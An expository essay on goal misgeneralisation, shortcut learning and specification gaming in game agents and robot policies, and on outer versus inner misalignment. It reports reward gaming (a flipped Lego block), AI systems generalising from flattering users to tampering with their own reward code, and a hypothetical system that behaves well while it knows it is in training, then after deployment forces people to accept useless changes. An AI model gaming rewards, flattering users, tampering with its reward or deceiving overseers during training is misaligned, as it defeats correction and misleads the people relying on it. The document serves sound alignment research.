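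## When does a robot pursue the wrong goal rather than simply fail?

A warehouse arm that drops a parcel because it can't grip the packaging lacks a needed skill, which is a capability failure. If the arm lifts the parcel cleanly but sets it down in the wrong bin, the cause may be goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations even though the feedback during training was correct. The clearest experiments on this come from simple games, where researchers can change one feature of a level and leave the rest alone.

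### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to control a character in the game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns any reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

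The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but "reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent had no reason to learn one rather than the other. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

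In the same game, altering the contrast of the images the agent receives produces a capability failure instead. Langosco and colleagues give this example in conference slides on the work.

The agent's behavior fit two wrong goals, "move right" and "go to the wall". To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which fits "move right". But the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training, gave its highest values just before the wall, which fits "go to the wall". The policy and critic had trained together on the same reward but learned different proxies for it.

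### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues say that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in a new environment while acting in a goal-directed way. To make "goal-directed" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in an episode:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first explanation treats the policy as an "agent" that pursues some reward R, and the second treats it as a "device" d, a rule that chooses actions without necessarily pursuing a goal. The η terms are priors, the plausibility assigned to each reward or device before anyone observes the behaviour. A policy counts as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories in the new environment.

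Suppose a robot takes ten steps across a warehouse floor, choosing one of four directions at each step. If it is a device that is equally likely to produce any sequence of moves, each sequence has a probability of 1/4¹⁰, about one in a million. If it is an agent that has one of 100 equally likely destinations and always takes the only shortest route there, each of those 100 routes has a probability of 1/100, about 10,000 times higher. The robot therefore looks like an agent if it follows one of these routes, and like a device if it wanders in circles, because no destination explains that path.

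Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a gridworld, a simulated maze of squares. They generated trajectories for two versions of a policy that had learned to reach a goal in a fixed place. The first kept going to the old place after the goal had moved, and the calculation gave it a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The second had memorised the path from start to goal and moved randomly everywhere else. When it started from a different square, the probability fell to 0.07, so the memorised path counts as a capability failure. From the usual starting square, both versions reach the same place, so an observer couldn't tell them apart.

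The calculation is difficult to use outside such small worlds. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable. For a robot arm with cameras, the definition is probably more useful as a guide to designing tests.

### Could the system have done the right thing?

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it also covers policies trained by behaviour cloning. Unlike Langosco's, it requires the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They count a system as capable of a task if, compared with learning the task from scratch, it needs only a little tuning to do it well, such as a reworded prompt or a small amount of extra training data. They describe this definition of capability as provisional.

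Suppose the warehouse adds a third bin behind the arm, and the arm keeps putting the new bin's parcels neatly into the right-hand bin. Under Langosco's definition, this is goal misgeneralisation, since the arm acts in a goal-directed way but fails at its task. Under Shah's definition, it depends on how the arm responds when engineers add a few demonstrations of the third bin. If the arm quickly learns to use the bin, it was already capable of doing so and had the wrong goal. If it has to learn the backward movement from scratch, this is a capability failure.

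Shah and colleagues require their examples to meet three conditions. First, the system behaves well in training and badly in the new setting. Second, it visibly retains some of its capabilities in the new setting. Third, an observer can attribute a goal to it, meaning that it scores nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task. A system can meet these conditions without having desires or a goal stored inside its network.

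In one example, an agent must visit coloured spheres in a particular order in a simulated 3D world with obstacles. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following, still avoiding obstacles skilfully but losing more and more reward, even though its inputs included the rewards it had just received.

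When the researchers instead flipped the agent's images upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. That is only a capability failure, and a much less harmful one. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, whereas the agent with the misleading partner ended far below zero because it competently pursued the wrong goal.

This example is more persuasive than CoinRun because nobody built the agent to demonstrate the problem. The reward was correct, and the agent never earned reward for following its partner. But its training also included a separate objective, predicting the partner's position, which may have made the partner easy to rely on.

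### A shift caused by success

In another of Shah's examples, the agent creates the unfamiliar situation itself. It moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point each time it collides with a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields until the monsters are gone, then on apples.

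The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. It often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields that were now useless. It ended with fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced grids without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

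This is covariate shift, because grids without monsters were rare in training and became common later, while the right action in such a grid stayed the same. The policy's own actions caused the shift, as with the warehouse arm and its tilted parcel, but here those actions were successes instead of errors. It is also goal misgeneralisation by Shah's account, because the agent competently gathered the wrong things. Covariate shift describes how the inputs changed and goal misgeneralisation describes what the policy did in response, so an engineer who finds one hasn't ruled out the other.

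### Arms that do another task

Several robot policies may be pursuing the wrong goal. In Xing's study, simulated arms told to put a spoon on a towel reached for a coke can. In LIBERO tests by Fang, Feng and colleagues, when π0.5 was given a new instruction in a familiar scene, it usually did the task it had been trained to do there.

π0.5 meets the first of Shah's conditions easily, since it nearly always succeeded with the usual instructions. It also retained its capabilities, because completing the practised task means finding, grasping and placing objects. The practised task is the obvious goal to attribute. And the feedback was correct, as far as anyone knows, since each demonstration showed a right way to carry out its own instruction. That last point separates these arms from those that opened the wrong drawer after training on Robometer, where the reward itself favoured the mistake.

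A policy trained on correct demonstrations can still learn to make almost no use of the instruction. *APT* (2026), a paper on how vision-language-action models (VLAs) generalise to new instructions, points out that a recording with T image-action pairs has only one instruction. The images and actions are therefore at least T times as varied as the language. The part of the model that generates actions usually starts with random weights and can learn to predict actions from the images alone.

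Shah's extra requirement is harder to check. In Fang, Feng and colleagues' tests, the robots did better on requested tasks when the practised task's object was absent, so they were capable of some tasks they had failed when it was present. Those cases fit Shah's definition well. In the episodes that still failed, the robots may have lacked the skill. A single figure for "did the wrong task" can therefore include both robots that could have done the right task and robots that couldn't.

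A policy can also have the right goal but lack the skill to achieve it. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, tested VLAs on 50 simulated tasks and found that, with unfamiliar observations, the policies often showed coherent intentions but faltered when carrying them out. An arm that reaches for the correct cup but closes its gripper beside it has a capability failure.

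The tuning test gives odd results when the right response is to do nothing. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six VLA checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) an empty instruction in simulation. The robot started moving in every episode, and with five of the six checkpoints it often completed a task that nobody had specified. The researchers then fine-tuned a policy to keep the robot still when it had no task. The tuned policy stopped completing tasks on such inputs, but it didn't reliably prevent movement, and the robot still started moving when the instruction was impossible to carry out. It seems more natural to say that the tuning hadn't taught the policy when to stay still. Shah's definition, read literally, would instead make this partly a capability failure, as if staying still were a skill the robot lacked.

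### A goal or a stored movement?

An arm that reaches for a coke can might be following the can, heading for the place where the can usually stands, or repeating a movement that happened to end at a can. Two changes to the scene help to separate these possibilities:

| What the policy has learned | If someone moves the can | If the arm starts from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the can | Goes to the can's new position | Still reaches the can |
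| Reach the usual place | Goes to the usual place | Still reaches the usual place |
| Repeat a movement | Goes to the usual place | Misses the usual place or gets stuck |

Both "reach the can" and "reach the usual place" are goals in the sense used by Langosco and colleagues. In one of their mazes, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. A policy that can only repeat a movement has a capability failure, because it resembles the memorised path in the gridworld. Moving the object is the more common test, but it doesn't show whether the policy is heading for the usual place or repeating the usual movement. To find out, engineers also have to change the arm's starting position or block its usual path.

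There is little evidence from physical robots. Xing's π0 arm often moved the bag associated with the camera instead of the one in its instruction, but that doesn't show whether it would have pursued the same bag in a different location. Two other studies come closer to answering the question, but they suggest different answers.

In *Affordance Field Intervention*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a "memory trap", in which a VLA repeats a trajectory from its training even though the scene has changed. They tested π0 on an AgileX Piper arm. It succeeded in 17 of 20 trials with the target object in its usual place, in 3 of 20 when they moved the object 10 cm along one axis, and in 1 of 20 when they moved it 15 cm. They illustrate cases in which the arm went to the object's old position, but the success counts don't show how often this happened or how often the arm reached for the object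 and missed. The drop in success could come from a wrong goal, a stored movement or poor aim.

Their remedy offers some evidence that π0 could do the task in some of the cases where it had been failing. A separate system locates the object in three dimensions and detects when the arm has stopped too far from it. It then moves the arm back to a better position, tries several points nearer the object, and selects the most promising of the movements π0 proposes from those points. Without retraining, success rose from 3 to 8 trials out of 20 at 10 cm, but only from 1 to 3 at 15 cm. This is a generous test of capability, though, because the other system found the object and brought the arm closer.

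Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, fine-tuned the policy π0.5 on a UR10e arm and recorded the network's activations, its internal numerical signals, while the arm put a soft toy in a bowl. They then inserted those activations into the network after instructing the arm to stack blocks. The arm did the toy task instead in 18 of 26 trials. When they swapped the two tasks, it did the block task instead of the toy task in all 26 trials. The arm never did the recorded task without the intervention, and did it in only one of 48 trials with random activations of the same size.

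Next, the researchers moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm. With the recorded activations, the arm went to the old coordinates in all 50 trials. It picked up the wrong block if one was there and closed on nothing otherwise. Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

That conclusion seems too strong for the physical experiment. At every step, the intervention replaced the signals in the last two of the 18 layers that generate actions. This left the current camera images little opportunity to affect the movement, so the arm would probably have repeated the recording even if images normally guide it. Without the intervention, the same policy went to the object's new position, which suggests that ordinary π0.5 was following the object with this arm. Grant and colleagues also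 acknowledge that their hardware results cover one model and one pair of tasks.

Looking for a goal inside the network doesn't remove the need for such tests, because a network can contain information about its task without using it to choose actions. In simulation, Grant and colleagues could identify the type of instruction from VLAs' activations with over 99% accuracy, even where the instruction had little effect on behaviour. In one test, π0.5 completed the task in 29 of 30 episodes after being told not to do it. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, found a signal in π0.5 that tracks how much of a task remains, but changing the signal didn't make the policy act as if it were further along.

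### Does any behaviour fit some goal?

A sceptic can object that the observer supplies the goal. The agent with the flipped images perfectly achieves "stay near the top of the map", and a gripper that closes on empty air achieves "close at these coordinates". If every failure can be described as achieving some goal, the term "capability failure" no longer applies to any of them.

Shah and colleagues' third condition addresses this problem by requiring that the goal be non-trivial and that the system achieve it nearly as well as possible. Following a partner through an obstacle course qualifies, but staying near the top of a map doesn't, because it takes no skill. Langosco's comparison addresses the same problem through its priors. A goal invented to fit one odd trajectory has a low prior probability, so it does little to make the agent explanation more likely.

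Neither reply clearly separates the two cases, because neither "non-trivial" nor the right prior has an agreed definition. In Shah's own monster example, the agent trained on short episodes collected too many shields, but fewer than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Shah and colleagues place its goal midway between the intended goal and always preferring shields. That may be accurate, but if observers can adjust the goal until it matches the behaviour, near-perfect achievement becomes a weak test. The robot results are also hard to classify. In at least a quarter of its episodes with new instructions, π0.5 did neither the practised task nor the requested one. Many episodes look like skilled pursuit of the wrong goal, but the policy as a whole doesn't pursue that goal near-optimally.

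Shah and colleagues also apply the term very broadly. They suggest that an image classifier that labels any animal in snow a wolf has the misgeneralised goal of detecting snow. On that reading, having a wrong goal differs little from relying on a misleading cue. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious and say that the two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. Behaviour cloning is also supervised learning, but a robot, unlike a classifier, acts over many steps, so engineers can put an obstacle in its way and see whether it still reaches the same result.

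Judging by behaviour can also miss a real goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studies agents that generate a target state and plan how to reach it. Sometimes the target is impossible to reach, and the agent's actions then often become erratic. An observer may see such an agent as a device rather than a system with a goal, even though its program contains an explicit one.

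The best answer to the sceptic is probably to derive a testable prediction from the supposed goal. "Move right" was a useful description of the CoinRun agent because it implied that the agent would go through a permeable wall, while "go to the wall" implied that it would stop. "Stay near the top of the map" implies that the flipped agent would return there if someone moved it, so the description would be wrong if the agent got stuck somewhere else. For the arms that reached for a coke can, a similar test would be to write down the supposed goal, move the can and the arm's starting position, and count how often the arm still reaches the can.

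## Do these failures belong in one category with specification gaming?

People can agree on what a robot arm has learned and still disagree about whether it is gaming its specification. Much of the disagreement is about what "specification" means. Some use it only for the training objective, while others also include the training data and environment.

The hypothetical warehouse arm that chose a bin by camera position was trained with a sound objective but on misleading recordings, so its specification was faulty only in the broad sense.

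### Is reward gaming a kind of shortcut?

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of one underlying problem. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on new examples from the same distribution, but fails when the data change systematically. In their example, a small network has to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the training pictures and moons in the other two corners, so the network learned to use location instead of shape. Nothing in the training data could have shown it which rule people intended.

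Geirhos and colleagues extend the idea to agents. They cite an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose, and they describe the loopholes in reward functions as "unexpected shortcuts". They suggest that shortcut learning also explains why robots often do worse in the real world than in simulation, and they list covariate shift among the older names under which researchers have studied the problem. On this view, the warehouse's misplaced parcels largely share an explanation: training produced a rule that scored well on the engineers' measure but wasn't the rule they wanted.

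Some cases fit both descriptions. Rudner and Toner use Amazon's résumé-screening tool as an example of misspecification, and Geirhos and colleagues link the same tool to shortcut learning. Past hiring decisions were a poor target for training, and gender was an easy cue for predicting them.

The flipped Lego block doesn't fit the definition of a shortcut, though. A shortcut policy does the intended task in familiar situations and fails in unfamiliar ones. The Lego arm failed to stack the blocks in the same scenes where it had practised, and the Tetris algorithm also failed at the intended game during training. A test in familiar conditions can therefore distinguish shortcut learning from specification gaming, if it measures the intended task rather than the reward.

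A defender of the single category could reply that gaming also involves a misleading correlation, but in the reward. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* describes gaming as a case where the reward and the true objective are correlated under normal circumstances, but optimization takes the system outside the range where the correlation holds. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize it.) For example, the height of a red block's bottom face is a good sign of stacking as long as the arm only lifts blocks, but not once the arm learns to turn them over.

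The resemblance is real, but the correlation breaks for different reasons. A camera shortcut fails because the scene changes, while Popov's reward failed because the policy's behaviour changed. Having two terms also helps explain the wrong-drawer experiment, in which an apparent shortcut in the reward model, Robometer, led the policy to game its reward.

### Are the training data part of the specification?

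Another argument for one category relies on a broad definition of "specification". Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards in theirs, because wrong assumptions about the world can make a task description fail as easily as a wrong formula can. For example, the designers of a traffic-routing system might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs. Designers usually make such assumptions because the detail never occurred to them.

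The warehouse's engineers made a similar mistake when they recorded each bin from its own camera position. If a wrong assumption about a simulator's physics counts as misspecification, it seems arbitrary not to count a wrong assumption about recordings.

A post titled *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* puts a similar argument in mathematical form. "Outer alignment" and "inner alignment" are terms from the debate about advanced AI. Roughly, outer alignment means that the training objective captures what people want, and inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that objective. Let π* be the policy with the highest expected reward over the training distribution:

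π* = arg max over π of E_train[Σ_t r_t]

A trained policy that behaves badly after deployment may still match π* on the training distribution, in which case the objective and the training conditions together permit a bad policy. Otherwise it does worse than π* there, which means training failed to optimize fully. The post concludes that, given full optimization, any failure to generalise from training to deployment is an outer failure. The camera arm would count as one, because no other rule fits its recordings better than the rule it learned.

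One commenter points out that, under this definition, adding a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every deployment input would be enough to create an outer failure, because the objective would then require good behaviour only during training. Another commenter objects that training and deployment always differ, so in practice every failure would be an outer one. The post's author replies that the two environments needn't match as long as the system's architecture is robust to the differences that matter. But this makes the architecture part of outer alignment, which seems to support the objection. In a later update, the author accepts that separating outer alignment from errors of generalisation is reasonable, but still finds the names misleading.

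Under a rival definition in the same discussion, an objective is aligned if every policy that is optimal for it behaves well, given perfect optimization and unlimited data. "Unlimited data" includes the situations the system will meet after deployment. The two definitions average over different situations, so they classify the camera arm differently.

In the warehouse, the camera now stays by the door. If half the parcels belong in the right bin, the camera rule misplaces half of them, while the instruction rule misplaces none. How to classify the arm's behavior depends on which situations are used to compare the rules. The two rules tie on the recordings alone, so the specification permits the wrong one. If all situations count, the instruction rule does better, so the objective was right and the policy failed to learn it.

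If the data are part of the specification, as in the broad sense, the camera arm's failure is a specification problem. That category is wider than gaming, so the arm wasn't necessarily gaming. The Lego arm was, because it satisfied its objective and missed the intended outcome in the same episode. The camera arm met its objective only in situations like those in the recordings, where it also put the parcels in the right bins. It missed the intended outcome later, in situations the recordings didn't cover.

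Researchers also distinguish between kinds of failure that occur during training. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. It separates systems that did what a task literally specified from systems that broke constraints their developers thought the training environment imposed, though it describes its categories as somewhat overlapping.

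### Can a policy game an imitation loss?

The remaining argument for one category is that an imitation loss is itself a proxy for completing the task. In de Haan's driving experiment, the policy that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded actions better than the policy without it, but drove only about half as far. If low prediction error is the proxy and distance is the true return, adding the recent path improved the proxy and reduced the true return, which looks like the inequality in Skalse's definition of a hackable reward.

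However, the two kinds of training respond to different things. Leaving out the number of steps, behaviour cloning minimises

L(θ) = average of ℓ(a_E, f(s, θ)) over situations s from d_E

while reinforcement learning maximises

J(θ) = average of r(s, a) over situations s and actions a that π_θ produces

The demonstrator's situations, d_E, don't depend on θ, because the operators finished recording before training began. The cloning loss also doesn't depend on what the policy's commands do, so training can lower it only by improving the policy's predictions of the recorded commands. Reinforcement learning can also raise J by changing which situations the policy reaches, including ones where the reward is easy to get. The Lego arm reached such a situation when it turned the block over.

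A copycat car also loses its good score once it controls the vehicle. The car in the red-light example would never set off, so its imitation loss would be high if someone computed it on the road, using the right actions as labels. The Lego arm, by contrast, would earn its reward for flipping the block wherever someone measured that reward.

Skalse's definition also concerns the return each policy earns by acting, and prediction error on recordings of someone else's driving isn't that kind of return. De Haan's result shows that held-out error was a poor proxy for driving performance, but not that the policy gamed it in Skalse's sense.

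This protection depends on the dataset being fixed. Suppose engineers instead used reinforcement learning to train the warehouse arm, giving it one point whenever its command matched the one an operator would choose at that moment. An arm that knocked its parcel off the belt might earn a point at every step by staying still, because an operator with nothing left to do would also stay still. This would be specification gaming even though the reward was for imitation. DAgger doesn't create the same incentive. The policy's actions affect which situations enter the dataset, but each new policy trains on examples that engineers have already collected.

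The argument that the loss is wrong is stronger when the policy can't observe what the demonstrator observed, as with the pedestrians hidden from the car's camera. The loss then favours a policy that relies on the brake light. When the pedestrians are visible, the loss favours the right policy, but training has failed to find it.

### A wrong specification and an incomplete one

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates the failures without relying on the narrow sense. Specification gaming occurs when the specification is wrong, for instance because the reward or training data creates incentives that conflict with what the designers want. Goal misgeneralisation can occur when the specification is incomplete, so that several goals fit the training data but lead to different behaviour on new data.

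By this distinction, Popov's reward for the Lego arm was wrong because it rewarded flipped blocks. The camera arm's specification was incomplete because the recorded commands were all correct but consistent with two different rules. The training data count as part of the specification in both cases, so someone who adopts the broad sense can still distinguish the two failures.

Other researchers use "underspecified" differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes many misspecified goals to under-specification, whereas DeepMind's paper links under-specification to goal misgeneralisation. Both usages make sense, because designers can omit a condition from the reward or a situation from the data, so it is more useful to ask whether training rewarded the wrong behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues point out that Popov's reward could have required the red block's top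 face to be above its bottom face, and the block to line up with the blue one. Without those conditions, training rewarded the arm for the wrong behaviour. The warehouse's recordings lacked some combinations of bin and camera, but they never showed a parcel going into the wrong bin.

Both papers accept that the two failures can occur together. DeepMind's paper cites an experiment in which AI systems were trained in environments that encouraged minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The systems occasionally generalised from this to tampering with their own code to change their reward.

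A failure may also involve no alternative goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a system's failure to satisfy its objective from a mismatch between that objective and what the developers intended, which would remain even if the system satisfied the objective perfectly. The warehouse arm that gripped a parcel by one corner made the first kind of error. It failed to act as the operators would have in a situation they had never recorded, and nothing suggests that it was pursuing another goal.

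*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* distinguishes five stages between wishes and behaviour: what the designers want, the best objective they could express in their chosen formalism, the objective they state, the code that implements it, and the objective that best describes the system's behaviour. Gaming comes from the gap between the best expressible objective and the stated one, tampering from the gap between the stated objective and its code, and robustness problems from the gap between the code and the behaviour. Popov's formula is a case of gaming because a better formula was available. The camera arm fits best under robustness problems because its code computed the loss the engineers intended.

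### Three criteria from the alignment debate

Researchers have tried to separate outer from inner failures in at least three ways. Richard Ngo's post *Outer vs inner misalignment* presents two of them, and Rohin Shah's AI Alignment Forum post *Pop quiz* compares all three.

The score criterion classifies failures by whether the original training objective would give the bad behaviour a high score. Ngo imagines testing a trained policy in a new environment without retraining it. Incompetent behaviour is a capability failure. Competent but undesirable behaviour is an outer failure if the original reward function scores it highly, and an inner failure if the score is low. This works best when the new environment is similar to the old one or the reward is very general. If the environment changes a lot, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward to it. A commenter on Shah's post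 objects that a score nobody gave during training can't have influenced the policy, so it seems a strange basis for classifying the policy's failures.

The feedback criterion classifies a failure by the feedback given on the actual training data. If that feedback was wrong, the failure is outer. If it was right and the system generalised badly, the failure is inner. Shah points out that this avoids hypothetical scores for situations outside training and is more closely connected to remedies, but someone still has to define wrong feedback. The definition could cover only rewards for bad actions, or also rewards for good actions chosen for bad reasons. The camera arm's classification depends on this choice. Every recorded command was correct, so the feedback was right if only actions count, but if reasons count too, it was wrong throughout, because the arm got a low loss for following the camera.

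The cause criterion classifies a failure by the main reason behind the behaviour. Ngo contrasts incorrect training rewards with inductive biases, the tendencies that make a network learn one rule rather than another when both fit its data. He suggests measuring how much engineers would have had to change the rewards to prevent the failure. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few training examples would have made a large difference, and inner if even extensive changes would barely have helped. But rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a policy does, and Shah adds that a failure often has no single root cause.

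### Applying the criteria to five failures

The table applies each criterion to robot and game experiments and to the hypothetical braking example. The feedback criterion covers only whether training rewarded bad actions, not the reasons behind those actions.

| Failure | Would the objective score it highly? | Was the training feedback wrong? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped block | Yes | Yes | The reward formula |
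| Wrong drawer after Robometer training | Yes | Yes, for wrong-drawer episodes | The reward for the increase, earlier training for most of the rest |
| Camera-position shortcut | No, if an operator labels the new combination | No | The recordings and the network's preference for visual cues |
| Latched brake | No answer without a new label from an expert | No | Disputed |
| Misleading partner | No | No | Training with a partner that was usually reliable |

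The flipped block is gaming by all the criteria, and the agent that followed a misleading partner is not gaming by most readings of them. In both cases, a program computed the reward, so researchers can check what score any behaviour would get. The partner-following agent lost reward for each wrong sphere it visited. The only complication is that it was also trained to predict the partner's position, and this objective is arguably part of the specification in the broad sense.

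The wrong-drawer failure is clear-cut under the score criterion. Robometer's published training recipe uses a threshold to decide that a task has succeeded. When Luo and colleagues applied this threshold to one set of drawer episodes, it classified 89% of wrong-object failures as successful, but only 73% of actual successes.

The cause criterion would classify only some of the same failures as gaming. After training on Robometer, the arm opened the wrong drawer in about 25% of episodes, compared with about 16% in the control runs, so the choice of reward accounts for roughly 9 of the 25 percentage points. The other 16 would probably have been there anyway, but Robometer gives high scores to those episodes too, so the score criterion would classify all of the failures as gaming.

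Ngo's two causes don't cover the main problem with the camera shortcut. The recorded commands were all correct, so changing them wouldn't help. By his measure, that makes the shortcut a clear inner failure. Yet engineers might prevent it by adding recordings of the missing combinations. The network also matters, since Gerigk and colleagues found that π0 took a viewpoint shortcut and SmolVLA didn't, though both had trained on the same tasks.

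The score criterion does not classify the latched brake, because an imitation loss compares a policy's action with a recorded one and is undefined in situations the demonstrator never reached. If no driver in the recordings sat braking at a green light for a minute, the dataset contains no label for that state. An expert could supply one, presumably "drive", and the car would then score poorly.

Experts may not agree on the correct command, though. If an arm has wedged a parcel against the belt's frame, two operators might choose opposite commands, and a third might want the arm to stop so that a person can pull the parcel out. The score would then depend on whom the engineers asked. The feedback criterion still works, because it depends only on the recorded commands. It classifies the failure as one of generalisation but doesn't identify the cause, about which de Haan and Spencer disagree.

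### Shah's argument against sorting mixed failures

*Pop quiz* takes its name from two scenarios that Shah gave to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first, an AI system proposes changes to software and earns reward when programmers accept them. The programmers always judge correctly during training. After deployment, the system forces people to spend all day accepting useless changes. The second scenario is the same, with the added detail that the system noticed it was in training and proposed useful changes to win people's trust.

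Most of the researchers classified the first scenario as outer misalignment, and almost all classified the second as inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent, because the second scenario only adds detail to the first. The scenarios don't specify whether the objective is the usefulness of a change, as programmers judge it, or the probability that a programmer accepts it. The system fails to pursue usefulness but satisfies the acceptance objective.

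A variant of Christiano's simulated hand raises the same problem in robotics. Suppose the training clips showed only real grasps and obvious misses, so every human judgement was correct. After deployment, the hand happens to hover between the camera and the object, and the judges would have approved this behaviour. This is an outer failure by the score criterion and an inner failure by the feedback criterion.

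Shah accepts that some cases are clear. He counts the boat that went in circles to collect points in the game CoastRunners as specification gaming, and the CoinRun agent as goal misgeneralisation. But he thinks most failures will be a mixture, and asks how many pieces of bad feedback it takes for a failure to count as outer. The same question arises in the drawer experiment, where Robometer wrongly gave high scores to a minority of the starting policy's failures and rightly gave low scores to most of the rest.

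He would rather use the distinction to organise a plan in which developers decide what good feedback is, build a process that provides it, then look for new situations where the system would act badly and fix those problems. He also prefers to talk directly about feedback quality and the data distribution. He is less confident that researchers are confused when they have time to think, since those who took the quiz changed their minds quickly in discussion.

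One commenter defended the categories for systems whose rewards depend only on external behaviour. On this view, both scenarios are inner failures, because training never rewarded behaviour the programmers didn't want. Shah agreed that the definition is consistent, but said it doesn't help with mixtures. Another commenter pointed out that the feedback criterion doesn't cover a failure during training. Shah suggested choosing the moment when the system begins to carry out its harmful plan and treating everything before that as training. A robot that continues to learn after deployment would need a similar cut-off.

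*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* attributes some of the ambiguity to narrow tasks, where people expect the reward to cover only the task itself and the training process to handle everything else. It proposes deciding in advance which responsibilities belong to the reward and which to training. This seems workable for robots. A designer who wants a cup on the left is unlikely to write a reward that mentions a blue towel in the background, so training would be responsible for making the policy ignore the towel. A commenter adds that outer and inner misalignment can be useful descriptions of threats even if developers don't solve them as separate problems.

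Alex Turner objects to the distinction even as a plan. According to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a short notice about his essay, he criticises the strategy of capturing what people want in a loss function, training on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. He argues that each step involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. Behaviour cloning offers modest support for this, because its loss has no term for finishing the task, yet the policies Fang and colleagues tested completed more than 90% of their usual LIBERO tasks.

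Shah's argument is convincing against giving every failure one label, but less convincing against answering the three questions separately. In the drawer task, a control experiment measured how much the reward contributed to the failure, so nobody had to judge which cause was the main one. An engineer with only one misplaced parcel and no control runs can't measure that.

### Classifying the four wrong-bin histories

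Each of the warehouse's misplaced parcels can count as a specification problem in the broad sense. Only one arm was gaming its objective.

| What led to the wrong bin | Was the objective wrong? | Were the data or inputs at fault? | Was it gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward sensor counted either bin | Yes | No | Yes |
| The camera position matched the bin | No | Yes, they left out the crossed combinations | No |
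| The parcel hung from one corner | No | Yes, no operator had recorded such a grasp | No |
| The arm repeated its last movement | No | Arguably, because its past movements were an input | No |

The sensor case is specification gaming under Krakovna's definition, and the score, feedback and cause criteria all point to the reward. The camera arm learned a shortcut. Its failure may also be goal misgeneralisation, if the arm would still find the left bin after someone moved the bin or changed the arm's starting position.

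The tilted parcel is a case of covariate shift that led to compounding errors. In Ngo's scheme, it is a capability failure, not outer or inner misalignment. Some people would blame the data for lacking examples of recovery, while others would say that no dataset can cover every bad grasp. The recordings can't resolve this disagreement because it is about what engineers should prepare a robot for.

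The arm that repeated its last movement is an example of the copycat problem. Calling this failure goal misgeneralisation would be hard to justify, because nothing suggests that the arm was trying to reach the left bin. It would probably have kept moving left if the bin hadn't been there.

### Which conclusions depend on the definition?

More robot trials wouldn't settle whether the camera arm had a bad specification, because that depends on whether "specification" includes the arm's recordings. They also wouldn't settle whether a copycat car does well on its objective, which depends on whether someone measures the loss on the recordings or on the road. The same is true of whether an arm received wrong feedback, which can depend on whether the feedback should take account of the arm's reasons.

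Other conclusions hold under any of the definitions. Training on Robometer increased wrong-drawer openings more than training on true completion did. The partner-following agent lost reward while it followed a bad partner. A policy that learns from fixed recordings can't lower its loss by changing the world.

Geirhos and colleagues propose that such failures share an underlying cause. This is partly an empirical claim, and researchers could test it further. They could take several policies that differ in how readily they learn visual shortcuts, train each one on the same flawed reward, and measure how quickly it learns to game that reward. If the policies most prone to shortcuts also gamed the reward fastest, that would be some evidence for a common cause. The robot experiments on shortcuts and on learned rewards have so far used different policies and tasks, so they can't show whether policies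 prone to one failure are also prone to the other.

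## How can the cause of a failure be found, and which remedy follows?

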